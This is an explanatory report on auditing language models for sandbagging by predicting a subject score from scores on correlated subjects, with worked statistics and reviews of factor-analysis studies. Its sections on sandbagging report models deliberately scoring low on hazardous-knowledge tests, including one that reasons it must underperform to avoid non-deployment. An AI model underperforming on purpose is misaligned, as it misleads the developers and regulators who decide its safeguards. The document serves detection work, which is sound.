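# Judging whether an AI model scores too low on one subject, given its scores on related subjects

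## What makes a low score on one subject suspicious?

Developers and outside evaluators test language models on separate subjects, such as chemistry, law, virology and computer security. Across many models, scores on these subjects rise and fall together, so a model that beats most others at college biology will usually beat them at virology too. An auditor can therefore estimate a model's score on one subject from its scores on the rest, and ask for an explanation when the real score is far lower. This check matters most for subjects with dangerous uses, where a low score may persuade a developer or regulator that a model needs fewer safeguards.

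### Testing a model subject by subject

The standard example of such a test is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and many of the questions come from practice papers for real examinations. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Some fields appear at more than one level, so high school psychology and professional psychology have separate questions and scores. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, each with four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%.

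The tester shows the model a multiple-choice question, often after a few solved examples from the same subject, and counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The model's score on a subject is the percentage of questions it gets right, and its capability profile is the list of its scores across many subjects.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought MMLU's breadth would make it good at finding a model's blind spots, and the first results showed many. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, averaged 43.9%, but its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, about what guessing would give. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 picked up facts more readily than procedures, and there was no reason to suspect a more troubling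 cause. MMLU has long been too easy for the strongest models, but its successors also report scores by subject.

Other tests use this format for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge close to the most sensitive material but leave out that material itself. Li and colleagues write that a model with a high score may still be harmless, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan, but that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse.

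That second reading matters because developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safety measures a model requires. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that scores below its true level could therefore reach the public with too few of them. The reading also depends on the assumption that a model's answers reflect what it knows. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for grading dangerous capabilities, more cautiously describes WMDP and similar tests as probes of what a model will disclose when asked directly, which may be less than it knows.

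### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The model may underperform on its own initiative, or the developer may arrange it, for instance by training the model to fail particular tests. The idea is older than AI safety. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) credits Teun van der Weij and colleagues with formalising it for tests of AI capability.

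The 2024 paper *AI Sandbagging* was the first systematic demonstration of sandbagging. As *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes, the experimenters varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before any question. One version told the model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might give away dangerous information, and a control version did not. The model readily answered correctly with the control prompt but gave wrong answers to the same kind of question with the sandbagging prompt, and its scores on hazardous knowledge dropped while its general scores held up.

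In selective underperformance, a model's score falls on some subjects while the others stay at their normal level. An auditor can look for this by comparing the model's scores across subjects. If the model lowered all its scores together, it would look like an ordinary weaker model, and the comparison would show nothing odd.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish capability (a system can do something) from propensity (it tends to do it without being told). Van der Weij's models were following an instruction, so the result concerns capability. Summerfield and colleagues also describe a later experiment that comes closer to showing propensity. The experimenters gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and mentioned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model did worse than it had without the warning and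 wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform, though the prompt had supplied both the goal and the threat to it.

Later researchers have reproduced underperformance on instruction, though not in every model. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to do badly on physics, law, psychology and economics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question. Meta's Llama-3-8B complied, and its score fell from 57.6% to 41.8% in psychology and from 49.2% to 30.0% in economics. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction; Qwen's psychology score slipped from 63.2% to 61.6%, and its economics score hardly moved. Cacioli gave the instruction on all four subjects, so these results show how far a score can drop on request, but not whether a small model could do badly on one subject while keeping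 its other scores up.

Training a model to do badly gives more reliable results than instructing it to. Taylor and colleagues used password-locking, which trains a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a particular string of text. They required each of their sandbagging models to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one evaluation. A malicious developer could do the same and keep the password secret.

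### From related scores to an expected score

Suppose a student gets high marks in chemistry and biology and then fails biochemistry. A teacher who sees only the last mark will conclude that the student is weak at science. A teacher who sees all three will want to know what happened. An auditor can treat a model in the same way, in four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many other models on many subjects, and estimate from them how the subjects go together. These models form the reference set. The model under audit has to stay out of it, because a manipulated score would distort the very pattern that the auditor wants to judge it by.
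2. Choose a target subject, the one whose score is in doubt, and predict the audited model's score on it from its scores on other subjects. The prediction is the expected score.
3. Subtract the expected score from the observed one.
4. If the shortfall is much larger than honest models usually show, look for its cause.

The target subject's neighbours are the subjects whose scores correlate strongly with its scores across many models. Two subjects can be neighbours even if their topics look nothing alike.

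Evaluators already reason loosely in this way. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, considered whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might have sandbagged on its software tasks. It thought the model had not, partly because the results were roughly in line with its expectations and with other benchmarks, and partly because it found no trace of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning. METR called this evidence weak. "Roughly in line" sets no margin, so an outsider cannot tell how large a shortfall would have changed METR's conclusion. A statistical version of the argument has to specify that margin.

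The table gives invented scores, in percent, for a reference set of four models. College biology is the neighbouring subject and virology is the target. The expected virology scores come from the straight line that best fits the four pairs of scores.

| Model | College biology | Virology | Expected virology score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 34 | 32 | +2 |
| B | 50 | 38 | 40 | −2 |
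| C | 60 | 46 | 48 | −2 |
| D | 70 | 58 | 56 | +2 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the biology score would predict the virology score exactly, and at 0, a straight line would not help predict it. A negative value would mean that one score tends to fall as the other rises. Here the correlation is about 0.98.

The standard deviation is the typical distance of the scores from their average. The four virology scores average 44 and have a standard deviation of about 9, so someone who knew nothing else about a new model would guess that it scores 44 in virology and expect to be off by about 9 points.

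A residual is the observed score minus the expected score. Once biology enters the prediction, the misses in this example shrink to 2 points each, and that typical size is the residual standard deviation, the unit in which an auditor judges a gap. (Four models are far too few for real work, and a prediction always looks better on the models that produced it than on new ones.)

A fifth model, E, is being audited. It scores 65 on biology and 36 on virology. The virology score is suspicious because the line predicts 52 for a model with 65 on biology. The residual is −16, eight times the typical miss. A score of 36 is not unusual by itself, since it is less than one standard deviation below the other models' average on virology, and model A scored lower. A sixth model with 45 on biology and the same 36 on virology would match its expected score exactly.

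### Absent, withheld or blocked

E may have a suspiciously low score because it lacks the knowledge, because it has the knowledge and withholds it, or because something outside the model blocks the answer. The residual would be −16 in all three cases, so the auditor cannot tell from the gap alone which is true. Summerfield and colleagues similarly complain that research on scheming too seldom sets out the mundane explanations that must be ruled out before a striking result is accepted. An unusually low score that does not come from concealment can be called an innocent anomaly.

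A model can lack knowledge of a topic because its training data covered the topic thinly or because its developer removed the knowledge on purpose. Li and colleagues removed knowledge from an open model, Zephyr-7B, using unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge. Its score on the hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A model that was sandbagging on biology would be expected to show the same pattern. To test whether their model still held the knowledge without using it, Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the right answers off the model's internal activity. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that the knowledge was no longer there in any easily readable form.

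If the knowledge is merely withheld, some change in conditions should bring it back, as the password does for a password-locked model. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the experimenters replaced the reasoning behind each sandbagged answer with reasoning the model had produced under a control prompt, the correct answer returned in nearly every case. Withholding need not be strategic. Taylor and colleagues list two ways a developer could cause it by accident: shallow unlearning that hides the knowledge without removing it, and training against refusals that stops a model from openly declining but not from quietly underperforming. An open refusal also counts as withholding if the scoring software marks it as a wrong answer.

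AI companies now commonly block requests using systems outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same weights, the learned numbers that store a model's knowledge. Fable, the general-release version, adds classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other topics. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, Mythos scored 80.3% and Fable 80%. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks in a command-line environment. Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%, and in about a fifth of Fable's attempts a classifier had triggered a switch to Opus, which scores 82.7% by itself.

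An auditor with access only to Fable would see a strong profile with a dip in cybersecurity, although its weights are as capable in that subject as Mythos's. The size of the dip would also depend on how the auditor accessed Fable. For developers who connect their own software to Fable, the default is to block the request and return a reason, so a scoring script that counts blocked requests as errors would record a much lower score than the app would give.

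The causes can also overlap. For some of its biological tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos, without the safeguards against harmful requests, so that caution would not lower the scores. Anthropic checked a sample of transcripts for sandbagging and found two in which this version was asked to design DNA fragments that would evade DNA manufacturers' screening. In both, the model reasoned that it should not try too hard at the evasion. Anthropic judged that this tendency was unlikely to have significantly affected its conclusions, but acknowledged that it added some uncertainty.

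## How closely do a model's scores on different subjects track each other?

Across thousands of language models, two numbers per model account for about 90% of the variation in scores on the 57 MMLU subjects. This result comes from principal component analysis, which replaces a long list of correlated scores with a few combinations of them. Researchers also use factor analysis, a related method, to estimate hidden quantities that could have produced the scores.

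### Principal components

The invented biology and virology scores from the previous section can illustrate the calculation. The analyst first restates each score as the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the four reference models' average for that subject, so that easy and hard subjects count equally. The first principal component is the combination of restated scores on which the models differ most. The second is the combination on which they differ most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For two positively correlated subjects, the first component is the average of the restated scores and the second is the difference between them, apart from a scale factor.

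| Model | Biology (restated) | Virology (restated) | Average | Biology minus virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.34 | −1.09 | −1.22 | −0.25 |
| B | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.55 | +0.21 |
| C | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| D | +1.34 | +1.53 | +1.43 | −0.19 |
| E (audited) | +0.89 | −0.87 | +0.01 | +1.77 |

Each subject's restated scores have a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1, so the two subjects have a total variance of 2. If the subjects correlate at r, the first component has a variance of 1 + r and the second has a variance of 1 − r. Here r is about 0.98, so the first component explains about 99% of the total variance and the second about 1%.

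Model E is almost exactly average on the first component, but its difference of 1.77 is eight times the typical difference among the other four models. Its low virology score lowered its average from about 0.88 to 0.01. With 57 subjects, one low score would barely change the average.

If every pair of N subjects has correlation r, the first principal component explains (1 + (N − 1)r)/N of the variance. For 57 subjects and a correlation of 0.7, that is 71%. With many subjects, the first component's share is therefore close to the average correlation.

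*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) analysed the MMLU scores of 5,452 models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on Hugging Face. Two components explained 90% of the variance in these scores. In one test, a procedure picked five subjects by repeatedly adding the one whose scores were hardest to predict from those already picked. Scores on those five subjects still had an average correlation of 0.66.

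Scores on advanced mathematics are somewhat harder to predict from scores on other subjects. When Smola instead picked five subjects to represent the whole test, professional psychology was the best stand-in for 27 of the other 52 subjects, a "miscellaneous" category for 21, and elementary mathematics for 4. The remaining two picks, college mathematics and abstract algebra, were not the best stand-in for any other subject, but the procedure included them because the other picks predicted them poorly.

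A prediction that explains 90% of the variance in models' scores on a subject can still miss by several points. If those scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical miss is 15 times the square root of 0.1, or about 5 points. The 90% is an average over all the subjects, so the misses will be larger on some of them.

### The general factor

Principal components divide up all the variation in the scores, including whatever is peculiar to one test, such as an awkward answer format. Factor analysis separates that part out. In its simplest form it treats each restated score as

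score = loading × factor + specific part

Models have different amounts of the factor, and the loading measures how strongly the subject depends on it. The squared loading is the share of the subject's variance that the factor explains. The specific part combines chance, quirks of the test and any real strength or weakness confined to that subject. If a model held down its score on one subject, the shortfall would also appear in the specific part.

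Psychologists have used factor analysis on human test scores for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman used the correlations he found between scores to argue for a general factor of intelligence. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to results for 29 language models on HELM, a varied suite of language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors fitted the results best, and they interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the fit fell below the usual social science standards, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models.

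In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac repeated the exercise on 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They expected the tests to group into abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get that structure to fit. One general factor behind every test, plus a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, did fit. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. Kearns reports that the general factor explains 65.6% of the variance, while *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives 85% for the same study. The lower figure is more consistent with the factor's average loading of 0.81, since 0.81 squared is 0.656.

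*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar pattern in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Only one factor explained more of the variance than would be expected from random data of the same size, and it accounted for 75%. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variation in scores on each.

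### Two dimensions across 133 benchmarks

MMLU's subjects share a format and a scoring method, which could make them look more alike than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected far more varied public results, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics, vision and web search. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score, because no developer runs every test.

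They describe the matrix as effectively rank 2. In a matrix of exactly rank 2, two numbers for each model and two weights for each benchmark would reproduce every score. To test the approximation, they hid some known scores and reconstructed them with different numbers of dimensions, and the errors were smallest with two. They also looked for blocks of models and benchmarks with no missing scores, and in each block two components explained over 90% of the variance.

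The reconstruction test is better evidence than the complete blocks, which were small. One had 42 models but only 4 benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only 6 models. Six models can differ in at most five dimensions, so two dimensions would explain much of the variation whatever the scores were. When Smola pooled 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, it took eight components to explain 90% of the variation. Sparse data also favour simple descriptions, because there are too few scores to estimate further dimensions reliably. There may be more than two dimensions, with the others too faint to measure from public scores.

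The first dimension in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix of benchmark scores is general ability. All 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction and with broadly similar weight, and it ranks models much as their average scores do. Because the reconstruction had filled in most of the matrix, they also checked the pattern using only the reported scores, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the first dimension.

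The second dimension separates kinds of work, with long-context tests (which require a model to use very long documents) and coding tests towards one end and competition mathematics and web search towards the other. A model's position on this dimension has little to do with its overall strength. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the much stronger GPT-5.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work that links this dimension to how much a model has trained on the kind of task in a benchmark. Two equally capable models can therefore have different strengths and weaknesses without either hiding any ability.

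### Why the scores rise together

A model that scores higher on law usually scores higher on virology too, although knowledge of one subject doesn't help much with the other. Developers raise both scores at once when they build a larger model, use more computation to train it, or train it on more and better text. The correlation can come entirely from these common causes, even if the subjects have no knowledge in common.

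Kearns measured how much of the correlation between tasks comes from model size, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list, and the lowest was 0.11, between a task on sports and a logic puzzle about liars. Kearns then predicted each task's scores from the number of parameters (the learned numbers in a model) and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

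Size leaves much of the pattern unexplained, and some of the rest probably comes from training. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They found that who contributed a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, against 4% for its architecture. They attribute the contributor effect to factors the leaderboard does not record, such as the mix of training data, the amount of computation and the tuning recipe.

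The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 also shows how much a correlation depends on the choice of models. The models Kearns used ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. When sizes vary this much, the large models outscore the small ones on nearly every subject, and that alone raises the correlations. An auditor who compares models of similar size should expect weaker correlations.

Leaderboards also exaggerate the evidence because many entries are lightly modified copies or blends of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues warn. Thousands of entries therefore represent far fewer independent cases. But duplication is unlikely to have created the correlation between scores. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 leaderboard entries to 591, partly to remove near-copies, and still found an average correlation of 0.73.

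### Is the general factor an ability?

Kearns's main criticism is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. If all the scores correlate about equally, they give no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability. Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size.

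Kearns's results support this only in part. A conventional factor analysis of the 19 tasks produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then let size influence the factors directly and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which scores rise with size. This analysis produced two large factors instead, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Rescaling the scores without allowing for size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to account for most of the change, and the number of factors depends partly on the scale an analyst chooses.

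Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures using models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. In the table, misfit measures how far the correlations implied by each structure differ from the real ones. Accuracy is measured on answers that were not used in the fitting. It is the chance that the structure ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

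| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities, no general factor | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
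| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

They preferred a structure with a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors, which did well on both measures. The most flexible structure, in the last row, matched the correlations best but predicted new answers badly, a sign of overfitting. A structure with separate abilities predicted answers just as well as the preferred one but did not explain the correlations between benchmarks.

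None of the six was fully adequate. Each underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related, and the flexible ones still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks. So a benchmark's name is only a rough guide to which questions belong together.

The general factor rose steadily with model size. Most of the benchmark factors did not, but the one for MMLU-Pro, the most knowledge-heavy of the six benchmarks, rose with size even after accounting for the general factor. Tuning could also make scores on different benchmarks diverge. Training to follow instructions was associated with a higher factor for an instruction-following test and a lower one for a test of reasoning about stories.

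An auditor can accept much of this criticism and still use the correlations. The auditor can predict a virology score from other scores as long as the correlation holds, whatever its cause. But knowing the cause helps the auditor tell when the correlation will fail. If model size and broad training data raise virology scores along with all the others, a model whose developer left virology out of the training data will score lower on virology than its other scores predict, even though the developer is concealing nothing.

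### Where scores track less closely

Most of these results come from tests in which a model answers questions. In an agentic test, the model carries out a task, such as repairing a program. It does this through a harness, the software that gives it tools and passes its actions to a computer. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were agentic by design, and the rest were adapted so that models could use tools. Each model ran once with a harness shared by all eight and once with its own developer's harness.

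With the common harness, the first component explained 73.7% of the variance and the first two explained 81.9%. Adding results from the developers' harnesses lowered the share explained by the first two to 77.2%, and the second component cleanly separated the two kinds of harness. Part of a model's profile on such tests therefore comes from the software around it, so an auditor should compare models that used the same harness. Because the analysis covered only eight models, these percentages probably overstate how simple the underlying pattern is.

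Some specialised tests, including LAB-Bench, were hard to predict from the others. LAB-Bench, used here as a set of questions about figures from biology papers, is a concern because it is close to the subjects an auditor may care about most. Scores on visual puzzles can also differ from scores on other tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave at most ten models a picture-based pattern test long used to measure human reasoning, and the results correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks.

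Correlations also weaken when a subject's test becomes too easy. As models score closer to the maximum, the real differences between their scores shrink, and chance accounts for more of the variation that remains. Shi and colleagues count 13 of their 54 benchmarks as largely saturated, with the best models scoring above 90%.

On a subject with 100 questions, the minimum on MMLU, the luck of which questions are on the test shifts a score near 60% by about 5 points and a score near 95% by about 2. If models' true levels have a standard deviation of 15 points around 60%, even a perfect measure of ability could correlate with their scores at 0.95 at most. If the models have all reached about 95% and their true levels have a standard deviation of only 1 point, that limit drops to about 0.4. The limit also drops near the bottom of the scale, where weak models are guessing.

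The 100% ceiling also makes the relationship between subjects curved. A straight line that fits weaker models may predict scores above 100% for the strongest, which will then seem to score too low even if they are not underperforming. Zeng and Papailiopoulos reduce this problem by using the logit, log(s/(100 − s)) for a score of s percent, which stretches both ends of the scale. On the logit scale, the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%. The logit can make the relationship straighter, but it cannot recover differences between models that are hidden by random variation in their scores.

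An unusually low score can still be easy to spot on a saturated subject. If every other strong model scores between 93% and 97%, one that scores 75% stands out, no matter how weakly scores on that subject correlate with scores on other subjects.

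## How is the expected score on a subject calculated?

An auditor who has a nearly complete table of scores can use linear regression to calculate the expected score as a weighted sum of the audited model's scores on other subjects. The weights come from the correlations between subjects in the reference set. Smola uses this calculation to save money by running a new model on only a few benchmarks and predicting its scores on the rest. An auditor can use it to check a score that the model has already produced. If most of the table is empty, the correlations may be too uncertain for regression. An alternative is matrix completion, which fits one simple pattern to the whole table.

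### Preparing the scores

The reference set should consist of models that answered the same questions under the same conditions, because a change of prompt or scoring rule can shift scores by several points. The auditor should leave out the model under audit and any modified copies of it, which may have inherited the same low score. The set should also be large, because a correlation of r estimated from n unrelated models is typically off by about (1 − r²)/√n due to chance. For a correlation of 0.85, that error is about 0.05 with 30 models and 0.01 with 400.

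The auditor may next convert the percentages to logits, which stretch both ends of the scale, because the same gap in points can mean more near the ends than in the middle. A model that scores 85% instead of the expected 95% makes three times as many mistakes as expected, while one that scores 45% instead of 55% makes only about a fifth more. On the logit scale, the first shortfall is three times as large as the second. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 have no finite logit, so the auditor has to move them slightly towards the middle before converting them.

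On a four-option test, weak models' scores cluster near 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the logit doesn't spread them out. Rescaling the scores so that guessing counts as zero would help. But a model that deliberately picks wrong answers can score below 25%, which would make its rescaled score negative and its logit undefined.

Researchers disagree on how much the logit helps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried seven ways of transforming scores with their preferred prediction method, and the median error was 7.77% of the true score with logits and 8.25% with raw scores. Smola, using regression, found that logits made no difference on MMLU and gave worse predictions on three tables with many missing scores. The choice of transformation matters most for subjects on which the audited model is expected to score near the top. An auditor should make this choice before looking at the suspicious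 score, because it can change the size of the gap.

The auditor then standardises every score, including the audited model's, by converting it to the number of standard deviations above or below the reference set's average on that subject.

The last preparatory step is to estimate the correlation between every pair of subjects. If only a few scores are missing, the auditor can calculate each correlation from the models that have both scores. Smola does this when a table is at least 90% full and has at least as many models as benchmarks. For other tables, Smola uses expectation maximisation. This method predicts the missing scores from the current correlations, then recalculates the correlations, allowing for the uncertainty in the predicted scores. It repeats these two steps until the correlations barely change.

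### The conditional mean

The expected score is a conditional mean, the average target score of models that have the same scores as the audited model on the other subjects. In standardised units, the formula is

expected target score = r C⁻¹ z

Here z is the list of the audited model's scores on the predictor subjects, r is the list of correlations between the target and each predictor, and C is the table of correlations among the predictors. Multiplying r by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives the weights.

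The inverse prevents double counting. High scores in biology and chemistry are both evidence of a strong model, but they are largely the same evidence. The more closely two predictors correlate, the more the inverse reduces their combined weight.

The formula gives the exact average if scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Statistical tests rejected normality for all 57 MMLU subjects, but Smola points out that this does little harm, because the formula has the smallest expected squared error of any linear prediction for any distribution, provided the correlations are right. Normality matters more when an auditor wants to turn a gap into a probability.

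The correlations also determine how far off the predictions should typically be. The share of the target's variance that remains unexplained is

residual variance = 1 − r C⁻¹ rᵀ

where rᵀ is the list r written as a column. The part after the minus sign is R-squared. To get the residual standard deviation in points, the auditor takes the square root of the residual variance and multiplies it by the target's standard deviation. None of the audited model's scores appear in this formula, so an auditor can work out the typical miss before testing the model.

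The accuracy of this forecast depends on accurate correlations. Smola used five MMLU subjects to predict the other 52. The formula forecast an R-squared of 0.921, and the predictions for models outside the reference set achieved 0.920. Smola also tried an early version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's public table, which had about a third of its scores present. The formula forecast 0.756, but the actual R-squared was −0.085, slightly worse than predicting the average for every model. An auditor should therefore test the predictions on honest models left out of the reference set before relying on the formula.

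Small errors in the correlations can also change the weights a lot when two predictors are near-duplicates. Suppose two chemistry subjects correlate at 0.98, and the target correlates at 0.90 with one and 0.88 with the other. The formula gives them weights of 0.95 and −0.05. An error of 0.02 in each of the target's correlations would be enough to swap them, and the weights would swap too.

A ridge term reduces this problem. Before inverting C, Smola adds 0.01 to each entry on its diagonal, where every subject's correlation with itself is 1. In the chemistry example, the weights become 0.78 and 0.11, a more even split between two subjects that carry almost the same information. The ridge is also necessary when the reference set has no more models than there are predictors, because C then has no inverse. However, it pulls predictions slightly towards the average.

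### A worked example

Suppose the target is virology, on which the reference models average 60% with a standard deviation of 12 points. The auditor predicts a model's virology score from its college biology score and its average score on all subjects in the battery except biology and virology. The correlations below are invented.

| | Virology | Biology | Rest of battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
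| Biology | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Rest of battery | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1 |

With two predictors, the matrix formula reduces to ordinary arithmetic:

biology weight = (0.90 − 0.88 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.88²) = 0.674

rest-of-battery weight = (0.85 − 0.88 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.88²) = 0.257

The audited model is 1.2 standard deviations above average in biology and 1.0 above average on the rest. Its expected virology score is therefore 0.674 × 1.2 + 0.257 × 1.0 = 1.066 standard deviations above average, which is 60 + 1.066 × 12, or about 73%. Using the raw correlations as weights would have counted the shared evidence twice and given an expected score of 83%.

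R-squared is 0.674 × 0.90 + 0.257 × 0.85 = 0.825. That leaves 0.175 of the variance unexplained, so the residual standard deviation is 12 × √0.175, or about 5 points.

The model actually scores 55% in virology, so its residual is about −18 points, or 3.5 residual standard deviations below zero. Whether that justifies a flag depends partly on how many models and subjects the auditor checks.

The weights in this example are too uncertain to justify three decimal places. If the correlation between virology and the rest of the battery were 0.80 instead of 0.85, a plausible error with 30 reference models, the weights would change to about 0.87 and 0.04. This model's expected score would barely change, because the model does about equally well on both predictors. A model with the same biology score but an average score on the rest would have an expected virology score of 70% with the original weights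 and 73% with the new ones. Errors in the correlations therefore affect predictions most when a model's scores on the predictors differ widely.

The auditor can also do the whole calculation in logits. The residual standard deviation is then in logits too, so the auditor should compare it with the gap in logits and convert the expected score to a percentage only for reporting.

### Tables with missing scores

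Most of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table is empty, and many pairs of benchmarks have only 5 to 12 models in common, far too few for a reliable correlation. Their method, BenchPress, fills the gaps by matrix completion in four steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to logits. Scores on other scales, such as chess-style ratings, stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark, using the scores that are present.
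3. Fit a pattern to all the scores at once.
4. Convert the predictions back to the original scales.

The pattern in the third step is

prediction = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The model offset is how far the model's average lies above or below the overall level, and the benchmark offset is the same for the benchmark. Standardising sets every benchmark's average to zero, so the prediction starts from the model's average. The last two terms are the rank-2 correction. Each model has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and each benchmark has two weights, b₁ and b₂. A model with a high a₁ gets a higher prediction on benchmarks with a high b₁ and a lower one where b₁ is negative. The correction can therefore represent a model that is better at coding than at mathematics.

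BenchPress finds these numbers by alternating least squares. It holds the benchmarks' weights fixed and finds the best numbers for the models, then holds the models' numbers fixed and finds the best weights for the benchmarks, and repeats. It penalizes large values, as ridge regression does. For the final prediction, it averages the results from ten random starting points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the method's accuracy by hiding some of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest of the table. Half the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. This median error was 4.4 points on a larger version of the table from August 2026, and 2.9 points on two tables built from other public collections.

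A median error of 4.6 points would mean a standard deviation of about 7 if the errors followed a bell curve. There are more large misses than a bell curve would produce, so the standard deviation is probably higher. Some of the error comes from the table, which mixes results from different developers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test with the same prompts can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using different testing software can change it by more than 5. An auditor who tests every model the same way should get smaller errors.

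They also tested simpler methods. The table shows the median error as a percentage of the true score, with all methods working on logits.

| Method | Basis for the prediction | Median error | Share of hidden scores predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | Other models' average on the benchmark | 15.56% | 100% |
| Model average | The model's average on its other benchmarks | 11.83% | 100% |
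| Nearest benchmarks | The model's scores on the benchmarks that correlate best with the target | 11.15% | 100% |
| Nearest models | The target scores of the models with the most similar results | 9.40% | 100% |
| Soft-Impute | A rank-2 pattern without separate offsets | 8.49% | 100% |
| Benchmark regressions | Separate regressions on several related benchmarks, averaged | 7.95% | 79% |
| BenchPress | Offsets plus a rank-2 correction | 7.77% | 100% |
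| Model regressions | Separate regressions on several similar models, averaged | 7.75% | 72% |

The regressions are nearly as accurate as BenchPress, but they make no prediction where too few scores overlap. Those cases are probably harder to predict, so leaving them out makes the regressions look better than they would otherwise. An auditor interested in a single well-covered subject could still reasonably use the benchmark regressions, which are easier to inspect because each one relates the target to one named benchmark.

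Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when model and benchmark names were removed, about the same as BenchPress's, and fell to 3.5 points when the names were visible. The names may have let GPT-5.5 recall published results, which makes this a poor method for an audit because the prediction could repeat a suspicious score that is already public.

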